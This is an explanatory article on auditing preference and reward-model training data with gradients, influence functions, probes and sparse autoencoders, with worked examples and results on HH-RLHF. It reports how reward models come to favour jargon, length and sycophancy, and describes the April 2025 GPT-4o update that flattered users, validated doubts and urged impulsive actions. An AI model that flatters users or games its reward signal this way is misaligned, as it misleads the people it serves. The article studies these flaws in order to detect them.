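# Using model internals to audit flaws in preference and reward training data

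## Preference data, its flaws and what can be read inside a model

Preference data consists of judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. After a language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers use this data to shape its behaviour, such as how long its answers run, when it refuses, and how readily it contradicts a user. The judgements contain mistakes and habits, and the model picks up some of them in training. Auditing preference data means looking for the bad judgements, preferably before training on them. An auditor can read the text or have another language model read it. Newer methods use the numbers inside a model as it processes the data. These methods are meant to show what a model will learn from an example, which may differ from what a human reader takes from it.

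### From a preference pair to a trained model

Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in making a pair: someone writes a prompt, language models produce two responses, and a judge, usually a person, picks one. The picked response is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Datasets differ at every step. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, human annotators compared an assistant's replies in conversation. On the public site LMArena, the judges are ordinary users, who tend to vote against refusals. The responses in the preference data for OLMo 2, an open family of language models, came from a pool of 20 models. The interpretability company Goodfire counts about 260,000 pairs in Dolci, a dataset behind later OLMo models.

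A pair can train a model by two routes. The older one goes through a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score, r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction: take the SFT checkpoint (the language model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and before any preference training) and add a linear layer that outputs one number. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns two scores into a probability. The chance that a judge picks the first response is σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable, which means minimising, over all pairs,

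−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

Developers then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT checkpoint. The best policy under that trade-off multiplies the checkpoint's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, so with a smaller β the scores change the probabilities more.

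Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the best policy backwards, which gives the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the checkpoint's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels, and the loss becomes

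−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]),

where π is the policy in training and π_ref the frozen SFT checkpoint. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with log-likelihood ratios in place of rewards.

Under both losses, the strength of the update from a pair is proportional to σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), so it is largest when the model's current ranking contradicts the label. A pair gets a weight of 0.12 if the model's ranking agrees with the label by two points, and 0.88 if it disagrees by two points. If the model's ranking is right and the label is wrong, the mislabelled pair therefore gets about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled pair on which the model is equally confident.

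The label also doesn't record why a response was chosen. A more accurate response may also be longer, warmer and full of bullet points, and the loss falls whichever of these differences the model learns to favor. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by writing the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, including some the developer wanted to reward and others that only happened to correlate with the labels.

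### Artifacts, exploits and label errors

A preference pair has a label error when its chosen response is worse than its rejected one by the dataset's own standard. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was meant to be the most helpful and honest one. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair from that dataset in which a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response describes an app for getting a jump-start, which helps with a flat battery, while the rejected one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

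An annotator artifact is a regularity in the labels that reflects how people judged rather than how good the responses were. In another HH-RLHF pair from Min and colleagues, the assistant says that Wells Fargo is an older bank than Bank of America, and the user looks this up and confirms it. The chosen response thanks the user effusively for checking, while the rejected one says it is glad to have cleared the matter up and offers further help. This pair alone doesn't establish an artifact, since a reasonable person might prefer the warmer reply, but it is part of one if annotators repeatedly favor flattering responses that have no other advantage. A pair can be both a label error and part of an artifact. The car example is a label error on its own, but its chosen response is also much longer than the rejected one, so it may also reflect a preference for length.

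A reward-model exploit is a property that raises a response's reward score without making the response better. It lies in the trained network, not in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two responses about the benefits of exercise. One reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The other makes much the same point in terms of hemodynamic homeostasis and adipocyte lipolysis. A reward model that scores the second response higher has an exploit, and training a policy against that model rewards writing in the same style.

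### How an artifact becomes an exploit

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a link between biases in preference data and biases in the reward models trained on it. They took 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which several widely used reward models were trained, and looked at pairs where only one response had a given surface feature. The response with the feature was the chosen one in 65.5% of such pairs for list formatting and 54.4% for jargon. They then tested four reward models trained on the collection, using artificial pairs in which a language model had rewritten a response to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest unchanged. They also asked people to judge 100 of these pairs per feature.

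The reward models picked the more structured version 89.5% of the time. This figure and the 65.5% come from different pairs, so the difference between them does not show amplification, and on the artificial pairs people liked lists about as much as the models did. Jargon is better evidence of amplification, because the tilt in the training labels was slight, yet the models favoured jargon far more than people did and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. The models did not amplify every artifact, however, and they picked sycophantic responses, those that flatter or agree with the user regardless of the facts, somewhat less often than people did.

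*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how preference data can make a reward model favour agreement on prompts in which the user states a false belief. Only pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one can have this effect. For each such pair, the paper converts the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response to log-odds, then averages the log-odds across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly and data is unlimited, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if annotators favour agreement on most pairs. For example, nine pairs on which they favour agreement 60% of the time contribute about +3.6 in total, but one pair on which they favour it 1% of the time contributes −4.6.

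Optimisation then magnifies any gap the reward model has learned. Suppose that annotators pick the answer that agrees with the false belief 60% of the time, and that the answers don't differ in any other way. The gap in reward is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β at 0.2, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/0.2), roughly 7.6. A checkpoint that agreed with the false belief in 20% of its answers would then agree in about 65%. A mild preference among annotators has become the model's usual behaviour, although no single label looks outrageous. The effect is small if the checkpoint almost never agreed with the false belief, because multiplying very low odds by 7.6 still gives low odds.

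Shapira and colleagues also tested the second half of this chain, from reward to behaviour, on public reward models. For each factual question on which a user had pushed a wrong answer, they wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples rose, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. This is good evidence that reward affects behaviour in the way they describe, but the step from labels to reward rests on the theorem, because the experiment did not examine the preference pairs used to train the reward models.

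### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One public failure shows what such a tilt can do at scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

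The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and that the update's changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may also have contributed, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separates their effects. Although the votes rated single responses rather than pairs, the suspected fault is the one Shapira and colleagues analyse, in which people somewhat prefer agreement and training turns that preference into a policy.

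Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the new model did well in a trial with a small group of users. That trial measured what users liked, so it could miss the same problem as the votes. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Comparing the upvoted responses with the downvoted ones might have revealed the bias toward sycophancy before training, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI's explanation covers the reward signal and not individual examples.

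### Gradients, activations and features

Tracing a behaviour to the training examples behind it, or predicting a behaviour from the examples, requires measuring what a model learns from each preference pair. Three kinds of numbers computed from the model's internals can provide this measure.

A gradient is a list with one number for every adjustable parameter of a model. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss on an example fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Min and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in their reward model, a version of Llama-3-8B, so the gradient for each pair has about 42 million numbers. An auditor can compare a pair's gradient with the gradient on a target set, a small group of trusted examples. Training on the pair also improves the model on the trusted examples if the two gradients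 point the same way, and makes it worse on them if they point in opposite directions. Influence functions refine this comparison by accounting for how the loss curves.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. Each layer produces a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Averaging these vectors over a response's tokens gives one vector for the whole response, and subtracting the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's gives a vector for the pair. A probe measures a particular property from such vectors. To build one, Bhalla and colleagues collected responses that showed a trait, such as overconfidence, and neutral responses to the same prompts. They averaged the activations of each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction. The further a new text's activations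 lie along that direction, the more of the trait the probe registers. A probe can find only a property that someone chose in advance. Activations take less computation to obtain than gradients, since the model only has to process the text and not work backwards through its parameters.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to remove that restriction. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector x, either activations or a text embedding (a vector that summarises a passage), as a handful of active features out of many. In the version that both Bhalla and colleagues and Movva and colleagues use, the encoder is one line:

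z = TopK(Wx + b).

W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of examples, an average of K per example, and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix rebuilds x from z, and training makes the result as close to x as possible, without using any concept labels. Movva and colleagues use only 32 features per dataset, with about four active on any pair, and get features such as emoji use or refusal. Larger SAEs tend to split one behaviour across many narrow features, so Bhalla and colleagues group features that vary together before interpreting them.

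Features are named later, usually by a language model that looks at examples where the feature has a high value and writes a short description. The description is a guess about what the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues test each description by having a second model apply it to new pairs, and they discard those that don't track the feature's values.

These numbers need not come from the model that the data will train, and their source affects what we can conclude from them. Min and colleagues take gradients from the reward model itself, so their scores concern what that network learned, but they have to train it on the suspect data first. Bhalla and colleagues take activations from the policy's SFT checkpoint, as does Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which traces a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to its training pairs. This checkpoint exists before preference training starts,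 and its activations show which differences between responses the model can already represent, but not whether it will learn to act on them. Movva and colleagues use a separate embedding model from OpenAI, which makes their method easy to apply to any dataset but only loosely a way of looking inside the model under training. They leave out mathematics and coding questions, partly because a text embedding is unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct.

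### Planted flaws, natural flaws and retraining

Evidence that any of these methods works comes in three grades. The easiest to obtain comes from planting flaws in a dataset and testing whether the method finds them. Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that they favoured the longer response, then measured how well their scores identified the flipped pairs. For 5% of Dolci's prompts, Bhalla and colleagues added pairs in which the chosen response showed a particular trait, in one case a habit of bringing up goblins. Because the researchers know which pairs they planted, they can count hits and false alarms exactly. But a planted flaw follows one clean rule, and the method's designers know that rule when they choose their probe or target set. Real annotators are inconsistent, and the habits that skew their choices are mixed with good reasons for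 preferring a response.

Finding flaws that no one planted is harder, but it is more informative about real datasets. The method runs on the original labels, and someone has to judge whether the pairs it flags are bad. Reviewers will find some wrong labels in any sample, so a fair test mixes flagged pairs with randomly drawn ones and hides which are which. Even a high error rate among the flagged pairs shows only that the method finds bad data, because the trained model might have behaved the same way without that data.

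Addressing that last doubt requires retraining the model from the same starting point, with the flagged pairs removed or their labels flipped, to see whether the behaviour weakens. The comparison needs a control run that removes the same number of pairs at random, as Goodfire's did, because a smaller dataset may itself change a model's behaviour. Retraining is the only one of the three tests that bears directly on cause, but it takes the most compute because each version of the data needs its own training run. The result applies to the flagged pairs as a group, and an intervention that removes thousands of pairs at once may include many harmless ones.

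## How influence functions score a preference pair

An influence function estimates how a model would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more. For a reward model, it estimates whether extra weight on one preference pair would make the model better or worse on the auditor's target set of trusted pairs. Retraining without each pair in turn would measure each pair's effect directly, but 100,000 pairs would need 100,000 training runs. The influence function replaces those runs with a calculation at the trained model's parameters. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

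### From one pair to a change in the target loss

Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ(pair) for the loss on one pair and L(target) for the total loss on the target set. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over all n pairs. Now give one pair a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

average loss over all pairs + ε · ℓ(pair).

The minimum shifts slightly. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so at the new one the gradient of the average loss and ε times the gradient of the pair's loss must cancel. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss changes by H times the shift. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which has a row and a column for every parameter and describes how the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the shift gives the rate at which the parameters move as ε grows:

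dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(pair).

The minus sign means the parameters move to lower the loss on the pair. The factor H⁻¹ makes them move further in directions where the average loss is flat, since a change there raises the loss on the other pairs only slightly.

The target loss changes as the parameters move, at a rate given by its own gradient. Multiplying the two rates gives the influence score:

influence(pair) = −∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(pair).

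A positive score means extra weight on the pair raises the target loss, so the pair is suspect, while a negative score means the pair helps. Min and colleagues use this convention, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the score without the minus sign, so a high score there marks a helpful example. Each pair already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n deletes the pair, and the predicted change in target loss is −1/n times the score.

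For the Bradley-Terry loss, the pair's gradient is

∇ℓ(pair) = −σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) · (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)).

The first factor is the weight from the previous section, which is large when the model's ranking contradicts the label. If the model has learned to match the label by a wide margin, the pair's gradient is small and its score tends to be small, even if the label is wrong. The same formula covers DPO, with β times the log-likelihood ratio in place of r.

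### An example by hand

In a simple example, the reward has two parameters, one weight for quality and one for length. Two numbers describe each pair: how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and how much longer. Training has produced the weights (0.5, 0.5), so length raises the reward as much as quality does. The target set is a single pair, (1, −1), in which the chosen response is better and shorter. We assume the Hessian H is 0.25 times the identity matrix, so H⁻¹ multiplies any vector by 4.

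On the target pair, the reward difference is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the model gives both responses the same reward. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 × (1, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5).

Now score a training pair (0, 1), whose chosen response is longer and no better. The reward difference is 0.5, σ(−0.5) is about 0.378, and the gradient is (0, −0.378). The score is

−4 × [(−0.5)(0) + (0.5)(−0.378)] ≈ +0.755.

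Upweighting this pair in training would increase the model's weight on length without changing its weight on quality, making the model more likely to get the target pair wrong. A pair (1, 0), whose chosen response is better but not longer, has the gradient (−0.378, 0) and scores about −0.755. If the dataset held 1,000 pairs, deleting the length pair would lower the target loss from 0.693 to about 0.692. Single pairs usually have effects this small or smaller, which is one reason their effects are hard to check by retraining.

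The Hessian only rescales the scores here because H is 0.25 times the identity. In this model, each training pair adds to H the outer product of its two differences, multiplied by at most 0.25, so this H describes data in which rewards are nearly tied and quality and length vary independently. If longer responses also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, H has off-diagonal entries of 0.125 and the two scores double to +1.51 and −1.51. Upweighting the length pair would then raise the model's weight on length and also lower its weight on quality, because each feature can partly substitute for the other in the rest of the data. Comparing gradients without the Hessian misses this effect.

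### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Min and colleagues train small matrices that LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds to a frozen network, but even these contain too many weights for the exact formula. For 42 million weights, the Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and fill 7 petabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert a matrix also grows with the cube of its width.

The method that they build on comes from Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*. It starts by replacing second derivatives with first ones. If a loss is a negative log-probability, as the Bradley-Terry loss is, then the Hessian equals the average of ggᵀ, the outer product of each example's gradient g with itself, provided that the labels follow the model's own probabilities. This average has no inverse when there are more parameters than examples, so DataInf adds a small constant λ to the diagonal,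 a step known as damping. It also treats each layer separately. Finally, it swaps two operations and takes the average of the inverses where the formula asks for the inverse of the average. The inverse for a single example has a closed form:

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · (I − ggᵀ/(λ + gᵀg)).

With v for the target gradient, g for the gradient of the pair under examination and gᵢ for that of each training pair, the score for a layer becomes

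(1/λ) · [average over i of (v·gᵢ)(gᵢ·g)/(λ + gᵢ·gᵢ) − v·g].

Every term is a dot product, so the formula contains no large matrix. The last term compares the pair's gradient with the target's, and the average corrects for directions that many training pairs share. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters in a layer, rather than to the square of that number as in the exact calculation.

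Both shortcuts lose some accuracy. The second uses an average of inverses, which differs from the inverse of the average. The error bound that Kwon and colleagues prove grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend DataInf for LoRA, whose layers are small. In their tests on RoBERTa, a language model small enough for the exact formula, DataInf matched that formula better than two other approximations did, though the match generally worsened as the LoRA matrices grew. The first shortcut is especially awkward for an audit because it assumes that labels follow the model's probabilities, and wrong labels are the least likely to do so. For a pair whose label the model contradicts by two points, the true curvature factor is about 0.10, but the gradient product gives 0.78, so suspect pairs count too heavily in the estimate of curvature.

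Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, keep the second derivatives and avoid inverting H in another way. The score needs only the vector x = H⁻¹∇L(target), which they approximate by solving the linear system (H + λI)x = ∇L(target). They use conjugate gradients, a method that improves an estimate of x step by step. Each step needs the product of H and one vector, which can be computed with two backward passes through the model without storing H. They applied this to a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, using λ = 0.01 and only the LoRA weights, about 1.2 million parameters. To save memory, they estimated each product from a fresh sample of 20 training pairs, so the system changes slightly at every step, although standard conjugate gradients assumes it is fixed.

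They also ranked the pairs by gradient similarity, which treats the Hessian H as the identity. The two rankings agreed strongly on the worst pairs but barely more than chance on the best, so including curvature changed the list of helpful pairs much more than the list of suspects. Other methods that need little compute, such as LESS, also compare gradients without a Hessian but first adjust them for the optimiser.

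Storage is the remaining obstacle. DataInf uses every pair's gradient at least twice, but 100,000 gradients of 160 MB each would fill 15.6 TB, so in practice the computer has to recalculate them. Min and colleagues instead compress each gradient once and store the result, using a technique called one-permutation one-random-projection. It shuffles the gradient's 42 million entries, multiplies each by a random +1 or −1, divides the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries and adds up each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same signs. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of matching entries keep their value because each sign is multiplied by itself, while the products of unrelated entries have random signs and mostly cancel.

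Compression shrinks each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB, so the gradients for 100,000 pairs take up 24.4 GB. Compressing them took 11.1 hours and scoring the pairs took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Scores from the compressed gradients detected planted label flips about as well as the original scores. An auditor can also reuse the stored gradients with a new target set, so checking for sycophancy after checking for length bias takes little extra compute.

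### Assumptions that fail in deep networks

The two-parameter example satisfies the assumptions behind the formula because its loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and training can reach the minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that the formula gives nearly perfect predictions for many changes to the data in such problems. But the loss of a deep network has flat directions and directions that curve downwards, and developers normally stop training before reaching a minimum. Min and colleagues trained for four passes over the data, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained for three. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined if H has a flat direction, because H then has no inverse.

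The usual repair replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a relative of the Hessian that cannot curve downwards for common losses, and adds damping. The calculation then works, but it measures something else. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues identified what that is and named it the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the trained model, put extra weight on one example, and minimise

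(average change in the model's outputs) + ε · ℓ(example) + (λ/2) · (distance the parameters move)²,

where a measure called the Bregman divergence gives the change in outputs. The repaired influence score approximates how the solution responds to ε. It describes how the finished model would shift under a small push from one example, with a penalty for disturbing everything else. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, accordingly reads its scores as sensitivity to extra weight and not as a prediction of retraining. For an auditor the difference matters. A pair that steered the model early in training, when later pairs built on what it had taught, could have a large effect on the final model and still get a low score.

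The derivation also assumes that the change is tiny. That is reasonable for one pair in 15,000, but an audit may remove thousands of pairs together. Attribution methods generally estimate a group's effect by adding up the individual scores. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, state this assumption in the guide to their software library. It can fail for annotator artifacts. If 500 pairs all reward length, deleting one changes little because the other 499 have the same effect, but deleting all 500 removes that effect. The sum of the individual effects would then understate the effect of the group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) addresses this problem and compares its group estimates with the full, nonlinear version of the response that Bae and colleagues defined.

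Training is also random. Two runs on the same data in a different order produce different models, and the difference can be larger than the effect of any one pair. No score computed from the data alone can predict this difference.

### How closely the estimates match retraining

The standard test trains many models on random subsets of a dataset. For each subset, researchers add up the influence scores to predict the loss on a held-out example, then check how well the predictions rank the subsets by their actual loss. A rank correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Quirke and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 400 retrained models and 50 held-out examples:

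| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few segments of the run, with one curvature estimate for each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the final model, with each layer's Hessian built from two small matrices | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Like the methods in the last two rows, the formula in this section uses only the final model. MAGIC instead treats the whole training run as a function of the example weights and works backwards through every update to get the exact derivative, so it needs neither a convex loss nor a model trained to a minimum. The run must be repeatable, with a fixed starting point and data order, and its result must change smoothly with small changes in the example weights, which is not true of some standard training recipes.

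Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in a setting closer to a reward model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma trained with LoRA on instruction data. When they dropped a random 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while EK-FAC and another established method, TRAK, did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they dropped more data, up to 20%, because it extrapolates linearly.

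In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead removed one text at a time. They did this for 50 texts from a set of 512, replaying the rest of the training run each time, and checked how well the scores ranked the texts by their true effect. On GPT-2, a method that follows the optimiser through training reached a rank correlation of 0.85, slightly above MAGIC's 0.83, and took less time.

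None of these experiments used preference pairs or tested DataInf, so they don't directly measure how accurate Min and colleagues' scores are. They do make it hard to defend a claim that a particular pair caused a behaviour because it scored high. But an auditor only needs bad pairs to be more common at the top of the list than elsewhere, which is easier to achieve than ranking random subsets whose effects differ only slightly. The results on HH-RLHF suggest that a noisy score is enough for this.

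Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on a corpus containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and on the same corpus with the sentences containing it removed. They took test sentences that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, which ties the ability to the removed sentences, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern or fact. The best result was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was at most 30%, though a keyword search found them every time. For facts it was at most 35%. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, and a relative of EK-FAC was the most consistent.

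Many of the remaining high-scoring sentences were related to the property but didn't have it, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. A high-scoring preference pair may likewise share a topic or phrase with the target set but not the flaw. Preference losses reduce this problem somewhat, because their gradient subtracts the rejected response's contribution from the chosen one's, which partly cancels whatever the two responses share. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar subtraction essential for two of their four grammatical patterns, but their sentence pairs differed in little besides the pattern, while two responses from a preference dataset differ in many ways.

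MAGIC may be more practical for this kind of audit than its reputation for heavy computation suggests. For each quantity it explains, it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is prohibitive for thousands of separate test questions, but the total loss on a target set is a single quantity. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC this way on a seven-billion-parameter model they had trained on biosecurity text, with performance on a biosecurity test as the target. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

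### What the target set lets an audit see

The target set affects the scores only through its gradient, so they cannot reveal a flaw that does not affect this gradient. The table below scores four training pairs against different target sets in the two-parameter model, using the weights and Hessian from the worked example. A positive score marks a pair as suspect.

| Target set | Better, same length (1, 0) | Longer, no better (0, 1) | Longer, slightly worse (−0.5, 1) | Longer, slightly better (0.5, 1) |
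|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and shorter (1, −1) | −0.76 | +0.76 | +1.31 | +0.32 |
| Better and longer (1, 1) | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.52 |
| Better, same length (1, 0) | −0.57 | 0 | +0.33 | −0.24 |
| Both (1, −1) and (1, 1) | −1.16 | +0.35 | +1.08 | −0.20 |

The label error in the third column looks helpful when the target pair's better response is also longer. The pair chosen only for length scores zero when the target responses are equal in length. The short target in the first row gives both pairs positive scores, but it also gives one to the last pair, whose label is correct. A positive score therefore means that a pair conflicts with the target set, which doesn't necessarily mean its label is wrong.

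Min and colleagues saw the same dependence in HH-RLHF. They measured detection by the chance that a randomly picked flipped pair scores higher than a randomly picked unflipped one, so 0.5 is guessing. With a target set of 2,629 pairs whose chosen response was shorter, their scores reached 0.800 on labels flipped to favour length. With the 3,492 pairs whose chosen response was longer, the figure was 0.202, so the flipped pairs mostly looked helpful. The two sets combined did worse than the first alone but still detected flips. All the flips favoured length, so this test gives an advantage to a target set that favours shorter responses and adds no extra penalty for flagging good long ones.

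The target pairs also need to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used 145 short-answer pairs from HelpSteer2, a different dataset with prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, detection fell from 0.800 to 0.620. The number of target pairs mattered much less. About 50 were enough for length and about 100 for sycophancy, few enough to check by hand.

This approach requires the auditor to know which flaw to look for and to be able to express it as a loss. Where no trusted pairs exist, a method from Quirke and colleagues builds a target from the model's own behaviour. It samples several answers to a prompt that brings out the behaviour, has a language model grade how strongly each answer shows it, and uses the grades in a reinforcement-learning loss. The gradient of that loss replaces ∇L(target), and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

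## What influence scores have found in human preference data

Min and colleagues tested influence scores on HH-RLHF by using them to look for labels they had deliberately flipped, and by having people judge the pairs flagged among the original labels. Other researchers have used influence scores to explain unwanted changes in a model's behaviour or to choose which pairs to train on.

### Planted length and sycophancy bias

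Min and colleagues planted a length bias by making the longer response the chosen one in a fifth of their 15,000 training pairs. Most of those pairs already favoured the longer response, so only 984 labels changed (6.56% of the total). For sycophancy, they had the language models GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rate responses from 1 to 5 for flattery and agreement, and averaged the ratings. They swapped the labels when the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one, but by less than 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of a second set of 15,000 pairs. The ratings are a rough measure. On a sample of 100, they correlated at 0.56 with two researchers' ratings, which correlated at 0.62 with each other.

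They trained a reward model on each dataset and computed an influence score for every pair against a target set. The target set for length contained pairs whose chosen response was the shorter one, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 pairs whose chosen response was the less sycophantic one. The scores reached an AUC (area under the curve, the detection measure from the previous section) of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy.

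Four other detectors reached only 0.53 to 0.62. Two used the reward model's confidence in the label and its overall uncertainty. The other two measured how far a pair's activations lay from those of the target set. Min and colleagues reported each of these two at the layer where it worked best, which gave them a small advantage. Distance from these trusted pairs measures how unusual a pair is, but a mislabelled pair on an everyday topic may not look unusual.

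For length, the simpler rule of flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer would have been a stronger baseline than any of the four detectors. It catches all 984 flips, because the researchers made each flip so that the longer response was the chosen one. Its AUC would be between about 0.64 and 0.70, depending on which of the paper's counts of longer chosen responses is used. That is higher than the AUC of all four detectors but lower than that of the influence scores.

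Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three worked examples and asked them which response in each pair was more helpful and honest. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy. The margins over Gemini were 25.6% for length and 11.9% for sycophancy. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not improve its results, though newer LLM judges may do better.

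These results look less impressive to someone who has to read the flagged pairs. The paper's appendix reports each detector's true negative rate, the share of unflipped pairs it does not flag, at a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the flips. For influence scores, this rate is 0.664 for length and 0.489 for sycophancy. The table applies these rates, and those of the best rival detector, to the 15,000 pairs in each dataset.

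| Planted bias and detector | Flipped pairs caught | Unflipped pairs flagged | Flips as a share of flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, influence | 787 of 984 | 4,709 | 14% |
| Length, model confidence | 787 of 984 | 8,956 | 8% |
| Sycophancy, influence | 500 of 626 | 7,345 | 6% |
| Sycophancy, model confidence | 500 of 626 | 10,105 | 5% |

An auditor who wanted to find most of the length flips would have to read about 5,500 pairs, with six false alarms for every hit. Finding most of the sycophancy flips would mean reading more than half the dataset, with about 15 false alarms per hit, and would turn up only one and a half times as many flips as a random sample of the same size. Flips are more common near the top of the list. Average precision, which averages the share of flips over many cut-offs, was 0.237 for length and 0.121 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.066 and 0.042 for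 a random order. Some real errors are counted as false alarms, because the calculation treats every label that the researchers left alone as correct.

### The original HH-RLHF labels

For the second test, Min and colleagues trained on the original labels and took the 100 most suspect pairs from each dataset, along with 100 random ones. Four people, two of whom had co-written the paper, judged the shuffled pairs without seeing the original labels. They chose the more helpful and honest response or called a tie. A pair counted as mislabelled if they preferred the response the dataset marks as rejected.

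| Pairs judged | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The most suspect pairs were mislabelled more often than random pairs, by 34 percentage points for length and 22 for sycophancy, with 95% margins of error of about 12 and 13 points. The method therefore finds errors that nobody planted. For sycophancy, it adds less than the figure of 55 suggests, because the judges also rejected a third of the random labels. The scores are not accurate enough to act on without a reader checking the pairs. Flipping the labels of the 100 most suspect length pairs would have corrected 47 labels but made 38 correct ones wrong.

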